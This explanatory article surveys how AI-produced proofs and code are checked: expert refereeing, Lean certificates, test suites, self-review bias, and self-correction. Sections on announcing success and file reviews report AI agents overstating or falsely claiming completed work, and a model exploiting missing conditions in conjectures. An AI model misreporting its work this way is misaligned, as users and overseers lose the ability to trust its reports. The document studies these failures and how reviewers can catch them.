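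Problem 7 took roughly ten times as much computing as Google's team had seen before, partly because candidate proofs needed more rounds to pass Aletheia's built-in verifier. Version A's proof passed the verifier but was wrong. It relied on a counting rule for geometric shapes that can fail when the shapes are infinitely complicated, and it never ruled out such shapes.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines that same proof and reports that GPT-5.4 has trouble locating the error. Without guidance, the model is likely to flag something else, such as an assumption that specialists accept by convention. Such a reviewer can reject a false proof for a bad reason, and anyone who followed its comments would fix the wrong step.

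People misjudged some of these proofs too. All three experts called version A's answer to problem 8 correct after a quick read, but a closer look showed that it was too sketchy in important places. Version B's answer to problem 7 was correct, but before the deadline Google's team guessed that it was wrong, because earlier proofs that complicated had usually been wrong. The seven experts who split over version B's answer to problem 8 agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much detail a publishable proof needs.

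Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also credits OpenAI with five apparently correct proofs and Aletheia with six. Together they apparently solved eight of the ten problems. OpenAI gave proofs for all ten, so readers needed experts to find the correct ones. Aletheia left four problems blank because it had no answer to them. Feng and colleagues designed it this way because they suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable. OpenAI's model apparently solved two of the four problems Aletheia left blank, so leaving a blank can mean missing a problem that AI can solve.

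### Thirty referees

The first round of First Proof had no formal grading. For the second round, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions, with two or three assigned to each, without knowing which system had written which solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Correcting an error counted as a minor revision only if the referee was sure that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone checking the fix.

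Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, three needed major revisions, and the referees rejected 19. At least one system solved each of seven problems.

| System | Solutions that passed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,190 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,800 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,010 |

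ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on the same model as the third entry but used far more computing power. Technical faults made ProofCouncil lose one problem and disrupted Momus's run.

The extra computing made a difference on problem 5, which concerns an equation with random noise. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt cost about $11 and was presented as a complete proof, but it quoted a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. This was the difficult point of the problem, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and produced a correct proof by a new route, which impressed the referees.

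According to the referees, the AI proofs tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". Some proofs cited papers for results that weren't in them. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove and credited it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. The academic teams had built citation checks into their systems, but the referees still found many bad or missing citations.

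These proofs are harder to grade than ordinary wrong answers, because a reader who checks only a few steps will probably pick correct ones. But at least five of the 19 rejected solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, although one of them then continued as if it were complete.

The results of a third batch, again of ten problems graded by expert referees, came out in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil and seven for GPT-6 Astra. Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted solutions to only five problems and got three right. Grades ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank, so a system could gain by recognising and withholding its own bad proofs. Siege left more problems blank than Astra, but its submissions were no more reliable. It got 60% of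 them right, compared with at least 70% for Astra, though a single problem either way would change the comparison.

### What a proof assistant checks

Refereeing takes many hours of scarce experts' time, and they can still disagree. A proof assistant such as Lean checks the reasoning mechanically, once a person or a model has written both the theorem and its proof in a formal language.

In Lean, a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from a = k + k and b = m + m, rearranges a + b into (k + m) + (k + m), and concludes that a + b is even. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems that Lean has already checked. A writer who can't justify a step may type "sorry" as a placeholder, but Lean then reports that the proof has a gap. Lean would not accept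 the vague appeals to standard arguments that annoyed the First Proof referees.

The most famous result to pass this kind of check is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

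The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Yet according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers within a day, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Using several checkers matters because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, then certified in a joint statement that the theorem's wording and its proof were correct, although no journal had refereed the proof. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, later confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

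The proof's correctness therefore doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of it. The checkers would have given the same result if Claude had been wildly overconfident or had no view at all. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, from the then unreleased model Astra, were likewise released with Lean certificates for every problem.

A proof assistant is also useful when a proof fails. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* is a mathematician's account of formalising the argument in their own paper, which a reviewer had suggested doing with the help of AI coding agents. The agents did most of the typing over several months, and the work showed exactly where the proof broke down. A model reviewer might have suspected the same step, but people would still have had to argue about whether it was wrong.

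Lean can check only what somebody has formalised, and Feng and colleagues point out that this is a tiny part of the research literature. A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, settled an Erdős problem that turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

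Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the question on paper, and that the question on paper matches what mathematicians wanted to know. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have studied it for more than 160 years. It is harder for a little-known conjecture that a model has copied from a research paper.

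Khaitan and colleagues, whose model was badly overconfident about its chances with 100 conjectures, ran into this problem twice. One conjecture is about smooth, bowl-shaped functions f(x, y) that satisfy the equation

Σ fⁱʲ wᵢⱼ = 0, where w = Dᵃ.

Here D is a positive quantity that depends on how sharply f curves, the wᵢⱼ are the second derivatives of w, the fⁱʲ are coefficients that come from f, and a is a fixed number. According to the conjecture as written, if a is outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3, any such f that also meets a technical condition must be quadratic, like x² + y².

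The model chose a = 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so w is 1 everywhere. The second derivatives of a constant are zero, and the equation turns into 0 = 0. Every bowl-shaped function satisfies that, including the model's example

f = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴,

which isn't quadratic. This disproves the conjecture as written and leaves the real question, with a different from zero, untouched.

The other conjecture concerns generalised surfaces made of weighted pieces. Roughly, if such a surface approximates a smooth one closely enough at a point, it must lie inside the smooth one near that point. The model built a stack of parallel planes that pile up towards a base plane, with weights that shrink fast enough for the stack to approximate the base plane as closely as required. But the original problem allows only whole-number weights, a condition that the list of conjectures omitted.

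Both disproofs answer the wrong question, but their Lean certificates are complete and among the strongest in the study. Most of the model's nine genuine solutions take some geometric facts as assumptions, while the two disproofs need none.

The researchers had an audit meant to catch mismatches. One model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions not to correct any mistakes. A second model compared the translation with the written source and listed the differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. All 13 statements in the final version passed, including the two that exploited missing conditions.

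The audit did find two omissions in an earlier draft. One statement lacked a change of scale, without which one of the theorem's conditions would have meant nothing, and the theorem about the weighted planes no longer specified that the weights weren't whole numbers. The researchers restored that detail, but non-integer weights are what make the example irrelevant to the original problem. The second model's check didn't treat them as an error because it compared the Lean statement with a written question that allowed them.

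Checking against the original publication would have caught the missing condition about weights, but sometimes the original is wrong too. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial Erdős problem that Bloom's website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then explained to Feng and colleagues that Erdős had misstated his own question in the paper. To notice such an error, a checker needs to know what would have been worth asking, and so far people who know the field have supplied that knowledge.

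### Software tests and answer keys

Software also has an outside checker, the test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. As with Lean, the model's opinion of its work doesn't affect the result. But a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests try 2 and 5, then 1 and 9. A function that always returns the second number passes both. Gaps like this help explain why so many of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed ordinary tests in Iyengar's analysis.

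Tests also leave out much of what matters to a maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. A change can pass every test and still be unreadable, duplicate existing code, or add a feature the maintainer doesn't want. Like the Lean certificates for the misstated conjectures, a passed test suite is good evidence that the work meets a written requirement but weak evidence that it is what people needed.

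Results in theoretical physics can usually be checked only against an answer key. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), the best agent scored 98% on 50 unpublished research-level problems, much better than any system did in First Proof's second batch. The agents were newer, and the physicists also chose their problems differently. They kept problems that agents could solve, since physicists meet such problems in their work, and gave the agents the tools they would have in practice. For First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues looked for problems that no standard approach would solve, and none of the models in their preliminary trials solved any of the ten they kept.

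When an agent scores this high, errors in the answer key begin to matter. On a test of 50 problems, one wrong entry in the key lowers a perfect agent's score by two percentage points. Suppose the agent and the key are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Then the chance that only the agent is wrong is 0.02 × 0.98, the same as the chance that only the key is wrong. When the two disagree, the agent is as likely to be right as the key, so someone has to work through the problem again instead of marking the agent down.

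Human solutions contain mistakes and unclear steps. Before the second batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues sent every human solution to an expert referee, and the problem authors revised some of them as a result.

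## Reviewing one's own work

Most of what AI agents produce never reaches an expert referee or a proof assistant. A coding agent changes a program, reviews the change and tells the user that it works, and the user may have little other evidence. A model can review its work in the same conversation, or a fresh copy of the model can review it in a new conversation, with no record of having written it.

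Three effects can make the verdict too favourable:

- Overrating plausible work: the model gives high marks to anything that looks competent, whoever wrote it.
- Self-preference: the model favours text in its own style over other text of the same quality, even if nobody tells it who wrote which.
- Self-attribution bias: the model rates the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

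Suppose a model rates patches (sets of changes to a program) out of 100. In a new conversation, it gives 70 to a faulty patch by another model and 75 to an equally faulty patch of its own. In the conversation where it wrote its own patch, it gives that patch 85. Overrating plausible work accounts for most of the problem, since the model gave 70 to a patch that doesn't work and that another model wrote. Self-preference adds 5 points and self-attribution bias adds 10. Moving the review to a new conversation would remove only the last 10.

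Researchers have studied self-preference the longest. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 recognises its own text, and they linked this ability to a preference for that text, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers traced the preference to familiarity. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own writing predictable. But a model can also choose its own answers because they are better, so this preference isn't always a bias.

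### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Fresh copies of the same model estimated the chance of success on each task. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, while another saw the finished patch already applied to the program. The copies could read and search the code but not run it.

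| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The models' forecasts after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. Their AUROCs were close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a high forecast was little evidence that a particular patch worked. All three models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

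The forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, even though they were based on less information. But with only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be chance. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch gave the reviewers no clear help, not that it harmed them. Kaddour and colleagues also write that reviewing a finished patch worsens calibration, but their numbers support this only for GPT, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Claude's ECE barely changed and Gemini's fell.

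A patch can mislead its reviewer. In one task, the coding agent had to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser by passing a setting to Chromium, the underlying browser engine. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to get the setting's exact name right without being able to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch saw tidy code that handled different versions sensibly, judged that the logic seemed sound, and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed. Tidy code is not evidence that the setting's name is right, so the reviewer had little reason to be more confident than the forecaster.

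Forecasts made during the work became less confident as it progressed. When a copy of Claude reviewed the work a quarter of the way through, it gave an average 58% chance of success. This fell to 37% at the halfway point and then to 17% at three-quarters, which is lower than the true success rate. GPT's and Gemini's forecasts also fell, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was mostly uninformative, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that the agents went on to solve as on those they failed. Claude's fell slightly further on the solved tasks. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first check and the last.

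Kaddour and colleagues tested whether the reviewers preferred their own model's work by swapping patches between GPT and Gemini on a small sample of 25. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so these ratings may reflect the overall quality of the patches rather than self-preference. Both reviewers also rated all the patches far too highly, so the main problem was overrating plausible work.

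Tests suggest that smaller models also judge their own work poorly. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, try each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. Models then had to pick a successful attempt for each task. An attempt picked at random passed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. Qwen reached 54% when judging its own attempts, while the much larger GLM-5.2 reached 65% on the same attempts. On one task from a harder set, Qwen succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

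Qwen and a second small model trained from it closed 28% to 45% of the gap between random and perfect picking on Qwen's attempts, and 22% to 47% on attempts by the other models. They were weak judges of both sets of attempts and showed no sign of particular trouble with Qwen's.

### Asking for bugs

A reviewer who asks "is this correct?" may look mainly for reasons to say yes. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt for the finished patches, in which they told the reviewer to look for problems, such as unusual inputs and gaps, and to report them before estimating the chance of success.

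One task was to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, include a certain identifier in its search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched how the program treats similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of passing. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further and found that the function that builds the final result from the fetched fields leaves out the new identifier. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance, and it did fail.

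The prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Drop in average forecast, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
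| Drop in average forecast, failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

A lower ECE doesn't prove that the reviewers found more bugs. When most patches fail, anything that lowers a reviewer's forecasts for every patch will bring them closer to the success rate. This seems to be all that happened with GPT. Its forecasts fell by nearly the same amount for working and failed patches, and it became no better at telling them apart. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE for GPT, 0.01, by mathematically adjusting its ordinary forecasts, without a second review.

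Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for failed patches than for those that passed, as they should if they were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, about twice the $0.23 for the ordinary prompt. Reviewers also remained overconfident, giving 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being right, down from 72% of them under the ordinary prompt.

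### The same patch as the user's or the model's own

In all of these reviews, the patch arrived as something for a fresh copy of the model to look at. Many coding tools instead ask the agent to check its work in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues tested what this changes. Their study covers ten models and several kinds of task. In the experiment on code correctness, a model received a reported software problem along with the relevant files, and wrote a patch in one go. The project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in one of three arrangements:

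- New conversation: the user supplies the patch, without naming its author, and asks for a rating.
- Previous turn: the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asks the model to rate it.
- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it within a single reply.

In a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings separated working patches from failed ones almost perfectly. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. The paper is unclear about which model these figures describe, because the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer but the accompanying plot shows GPT-5 reviewing its own code.

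The AUROC fell because self-attribution bias raised the ratings of failed patches, which a review is supposed to catch, more than those of working ones. Raising all ratings equally wouldn't have lowered it.

The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself and the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch there, the reviewer mostly rated it as accurately as before, with an AUROC of 0.99. The model's own patch also got accurate ratings when it arrived in a new conversation. Testing can therefore easily miss the bias. A developer who tests a reviewer on a stored collection of other models' patches will see an AUROC of 0.99, and may then have it review its own patches in the conversation where it wrote them, where it is less accurate.

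Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. In a version of the experiment about security flaws, Khullar and colleagues showed the reviewer a patch in a new conversation and said that it had written the patch, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Varying how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating such patches didn't consistently change the bias either.

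Psychologists have found that people also put more into a failing course of action because they started it, and remember their past choices as better than the alternatives they rejected. Khullar and colleagues draw this comparison, but neither they nor Kaddour and colleagues asked programmers to rate their own patches, so these studies don't show whether models are worse than people at judging their own work. Models have one practical advantage, since a developer can give the patch to a fresh copy that has no memory of writing it. A related weakness, called the self-correction blind spot, is that models fix errors in other people's text but leave identical ones in their own.

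### Near chance in one study, near perfect in the other

Kaddour and colleagues found that fresh copies of a model could barely tell working patches from failed ones, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Khullar and colleagues used almost the same setup, presenting a patch in a new conversation, and found an AUROC of 0.99. Self-attribution bias can't explain the difference, because in neither case did the model review the patch in the conversation where it wrote it.

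The patches themselves probably explain most of it. Khullar and colleagues took their problems from the original SWE-bench, an older and easier set than SWE-bench Pro. They removed the easiest problems by keeping only those a weaker model had failed to solve, but they also gave the model the relevant files and had it write each patch in a single pass. Some of the failed patches may have been obviously broken. The agents in the other study worked for up to about 15 minutes and changed several files, so even their failed patches had been revised a good deal. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where verifiers caught weak models' mistakes much more often than strong models' mistakes.

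Familiarity with the fixes may also have helped, though neither study tests this. The original SWE-bench consists of real problems from public software projects, and a model that saw the accepted fix in training could recognise a correct patch without understanding why it works.

Khullar and colleagues described each rating level in words, with 9 or 10 meaning that the patch should pass all tests, while Kaddour and colleagues asked for a percentage. This difference matters less than one might expect, because AUROC depends only on how the ratings order the patches. But a reviewer that gives nearly every patch the same rating gets an AUROC near 0.5. Gemini's reviews had this problem, with most forecasts close to 100% whether the patch worked or not.

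The figure of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about how well a model will review long, complicated work. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is better evidence, because both figures come from the same reviewer rating the same kind of patch. Neither study measured how much self-attribution bias would add to the overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro.

### When hindsight helps

Seeing the result of the work does help in some settings. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models as agents in simulated homes. A typical task is to wash one's face and then eat some bread. At each step, the agent gets a picture of what is in front of it and a list of visible objects with their states, then chooses an action such as opening a door or picking something up. The simulator sometimes makes the agent drop an object, leaves a door stuck or turns the lights back on, and the agent has to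 notice this without being told.

Before starting, the agent named the parts of the task it expected to complete, with its confidence that the list was exactly right. Afterwards, the same agent looked at the final scene and the record of its actions, and named the parts it had completed. On a sample of 100 tasks, all eight models judged the outcome more accurately afterwards than beforehand. Their ECE also fell:

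| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.261 | 0.092 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.336 | 0.130 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.492 | 0.331 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.552 | 0.354 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
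| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.401 | 0.221 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

AUROC rose for only five of the eight. Here it measures whether confidence separates accurate reports from inaccurate ones, rather than successes from failures, so an agent gets credit for correctly reporting that it failed.

These results are consistent with the ones about patches, because hindsight seems to help much more when the reviewer can see the outcome than when they have to work it out. Before an agent starts a household task, nobody can know whether the simulator will make it drop the bread, but afterwards anyone can see the bread on the floor. A reviewer who can't run a finished patch has no such evidence of whether it works.

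Even so, the agents generally thought they had completed more than they had. In one run, the agent picked up an aubergine instead of the bread, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence, saying it had eaten the bread. In another, the simulator made the agent drop its bread, and the agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and its hunger level hadn't changed. In the last third of a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points. Self-attribution bias may have contributed, because each agent reviewed its own actions with access to the full record. Yang, Wang and colleagues didn't compare this with a review by a fresh copy of the model.

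### Announcing success

Agents can also ignore evidence they already have. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the data and code from five published machine-learning papers, with each paper's own method removed, and asked them to beat the older methods that remained. An agent running on GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the removed method.

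In another run, on a task about training simulated robots, the agent announced that "Returns should improve substantially" when its returns, the scores on this task, were near zero. Later it wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" with an average return of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that each announcement followed a change to the code or the launch of a job, not a test.

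In a different run, an agent using Claude Code started a training job whose log file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. Over the next eight hours, the agent checked the file at least six times and found the same size and time stamp. It noted that the time stamp was stuck, but decided that the output might not have been written to the file yet, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. The researchers picked these striking cases from more than 35 runs, so the cases don't show how often agents do this.

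*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with what changed in a set of simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signalled when they were done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The paper also warns against having another model judge success from the conversation, because confident closing messages sway such judges too.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of claim by asking agents running on 12 models to review a set of files and say how much they had covered. One task was to look for security problems in a billing program. All the files fitted within the models' limits on text, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete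 reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Recognising that a review was incomplete required no difficult judgement, because the agent's own conversation included a record of which files it had opened. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that the review was incomplete in 25 of 61 such cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in three of 59.

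The problem also occurs in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), 162 of 435 reports from real programming sessions (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported, without checking, that the tables would now exist when needed. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code discarded every instruction for creating the tables because each one began with a comment. Among 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected, 69% likewise overstated success.

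AI companies now track such claims themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in coding sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. An earlier improvement appears to have been large. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's June report by the marketing agency Digital Applied, 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's.

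Yet Fable 5 did much worse in the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied. It left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete but claimed that 39 of those were complete. Evidently, a model can summarize its work honestly in one kind of task but not in another.

A separate reviewer with access to the records can catch many of these claims. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of what the agents had done. They scored it by macro-F1, which rewards catching bad reports without flagging good ones. The model scored about 80% when asked only whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, and 93% when asked to compare each claim with the records, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting.

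## Self-correction: whether a second look improves the answer

The model that reviews an answer is often the one that wrote it, and it has to fix any mistake it finds. A user asks "are you sure?", or software automatically requests a second draft, and the new answer replaces the old one without anyone comparing the two. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside feedback such as a tool, test or answer key.

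In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its answer using only the information it had the first time. Correcting an answer is easier with new information, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and repairs the faulty line, or when a model looks up a date or learns from the user that its answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself without new information didn't give the right answer at first. One possible reason is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Another is that a second look lets the model do more computation.

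Correction involves up to three steps. A model that adds 47 and 38 and gets 75 can suspect that something is wrong, find where it forgot to carry the one, and redo that part of the sum. It can also skip the first two steps and solve the whole problem from scratch.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let *a* be the model's accuracy before revision, *w* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is

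a(1 − b) + (1 − a)w.

If a model's first answers are 80% correct (a = 0.80), and revision repairs 20% of the wrong ones (w = 0.20) and spoils 8% of the right ones (b = 0.08), accuracy falls to 77.6%. Out of 100 answers, revision repairs 4 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 6.4 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls even though the model is two and a half times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

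Revision therefore helps only if w/b is greater than a/(1 − a). A more accurate model needs a more reliable check, because this threshold rises from 1 at 50% accuracy to 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on three sets of questions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations implies a cause. Some of the published counts give these rates:

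| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (w) | Right answers spoiled (b) | w/b | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 2.0 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
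| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Revision still made the larger model less accurate, because almost nine in ten of its first answers were right, which left few errors to correct. A model that started at 80% accuracy and revised its answers at the smaller model's rates, for both corrections and new errors, would fall to about 72%.

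The gain of 25.5 points is also a little suspicious. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model of about the same size got 88% on GSM8K at the first attempt. The prompt or a limit on answer length may have lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first score, in which case the second pass mostly made up for a bad first one.

More rounds of revision don't make up for poor revising. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model corrects wrong answers at a rate w and spoils right ones at a rate b, and both rates stay the same from round to round, its accuracy approaches w/(w + b) wherever it started. With w = 0.20 and b = 0.08, that limit is 71.4%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 77.6%, then 75.9%, and continues towards the limit, while a model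 that starts at 60% climbs towards it. In the paper's experiments, measured accuracy closely followed the predicted curves over five rounds of revision.

The formula also shows why an answer key helps so much. If the key prevents the model from changing any right answer, b is zero and the limit is 100%, however small w is.

### Self-Refine and its critics

Early results made self-correction look easy. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write an answer, write feedback on it, and revise the answer using that feedback, for up to four rounds. A few worked examples guided the model at each step. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

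The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. In one task, the model had to reply to a user interested in table tennis. It criticised its first reply for telling the user nothing about the sport, then wrote a second that described the sport and asked whether the user had played before. With GPT-4, judges preferred the revised replies in 74.6% of comparisons and the originals in 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues count this as a gain of 49.2 points, but that figure isn't comparable with a rise in accuracy, because a revision that won 50% of comparisons would be no improvement.

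Mathematics scores barely improved. GPT-4's rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded five points.

Huang and colleagues then examined why other researchers had reported gains in reasoning. Two earlier methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised a right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. To keep its accuracy at 95.5%, GPT-4 would have had to be 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

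On multiple-choice questions the answer key helps even more, because a model that learns its first choice was wrong can try another. GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8% on one set of common-sense questions. Its score rose to 89.7% when it corrected itself with the key, but dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction without it.

The prompt may partly explain that collapse, since the model was asked to find problems with its answer, which implied that there were some. Accuracy fell less with more neutral prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question out of 200. But none of the prompts they tried on GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 improved accuracy.

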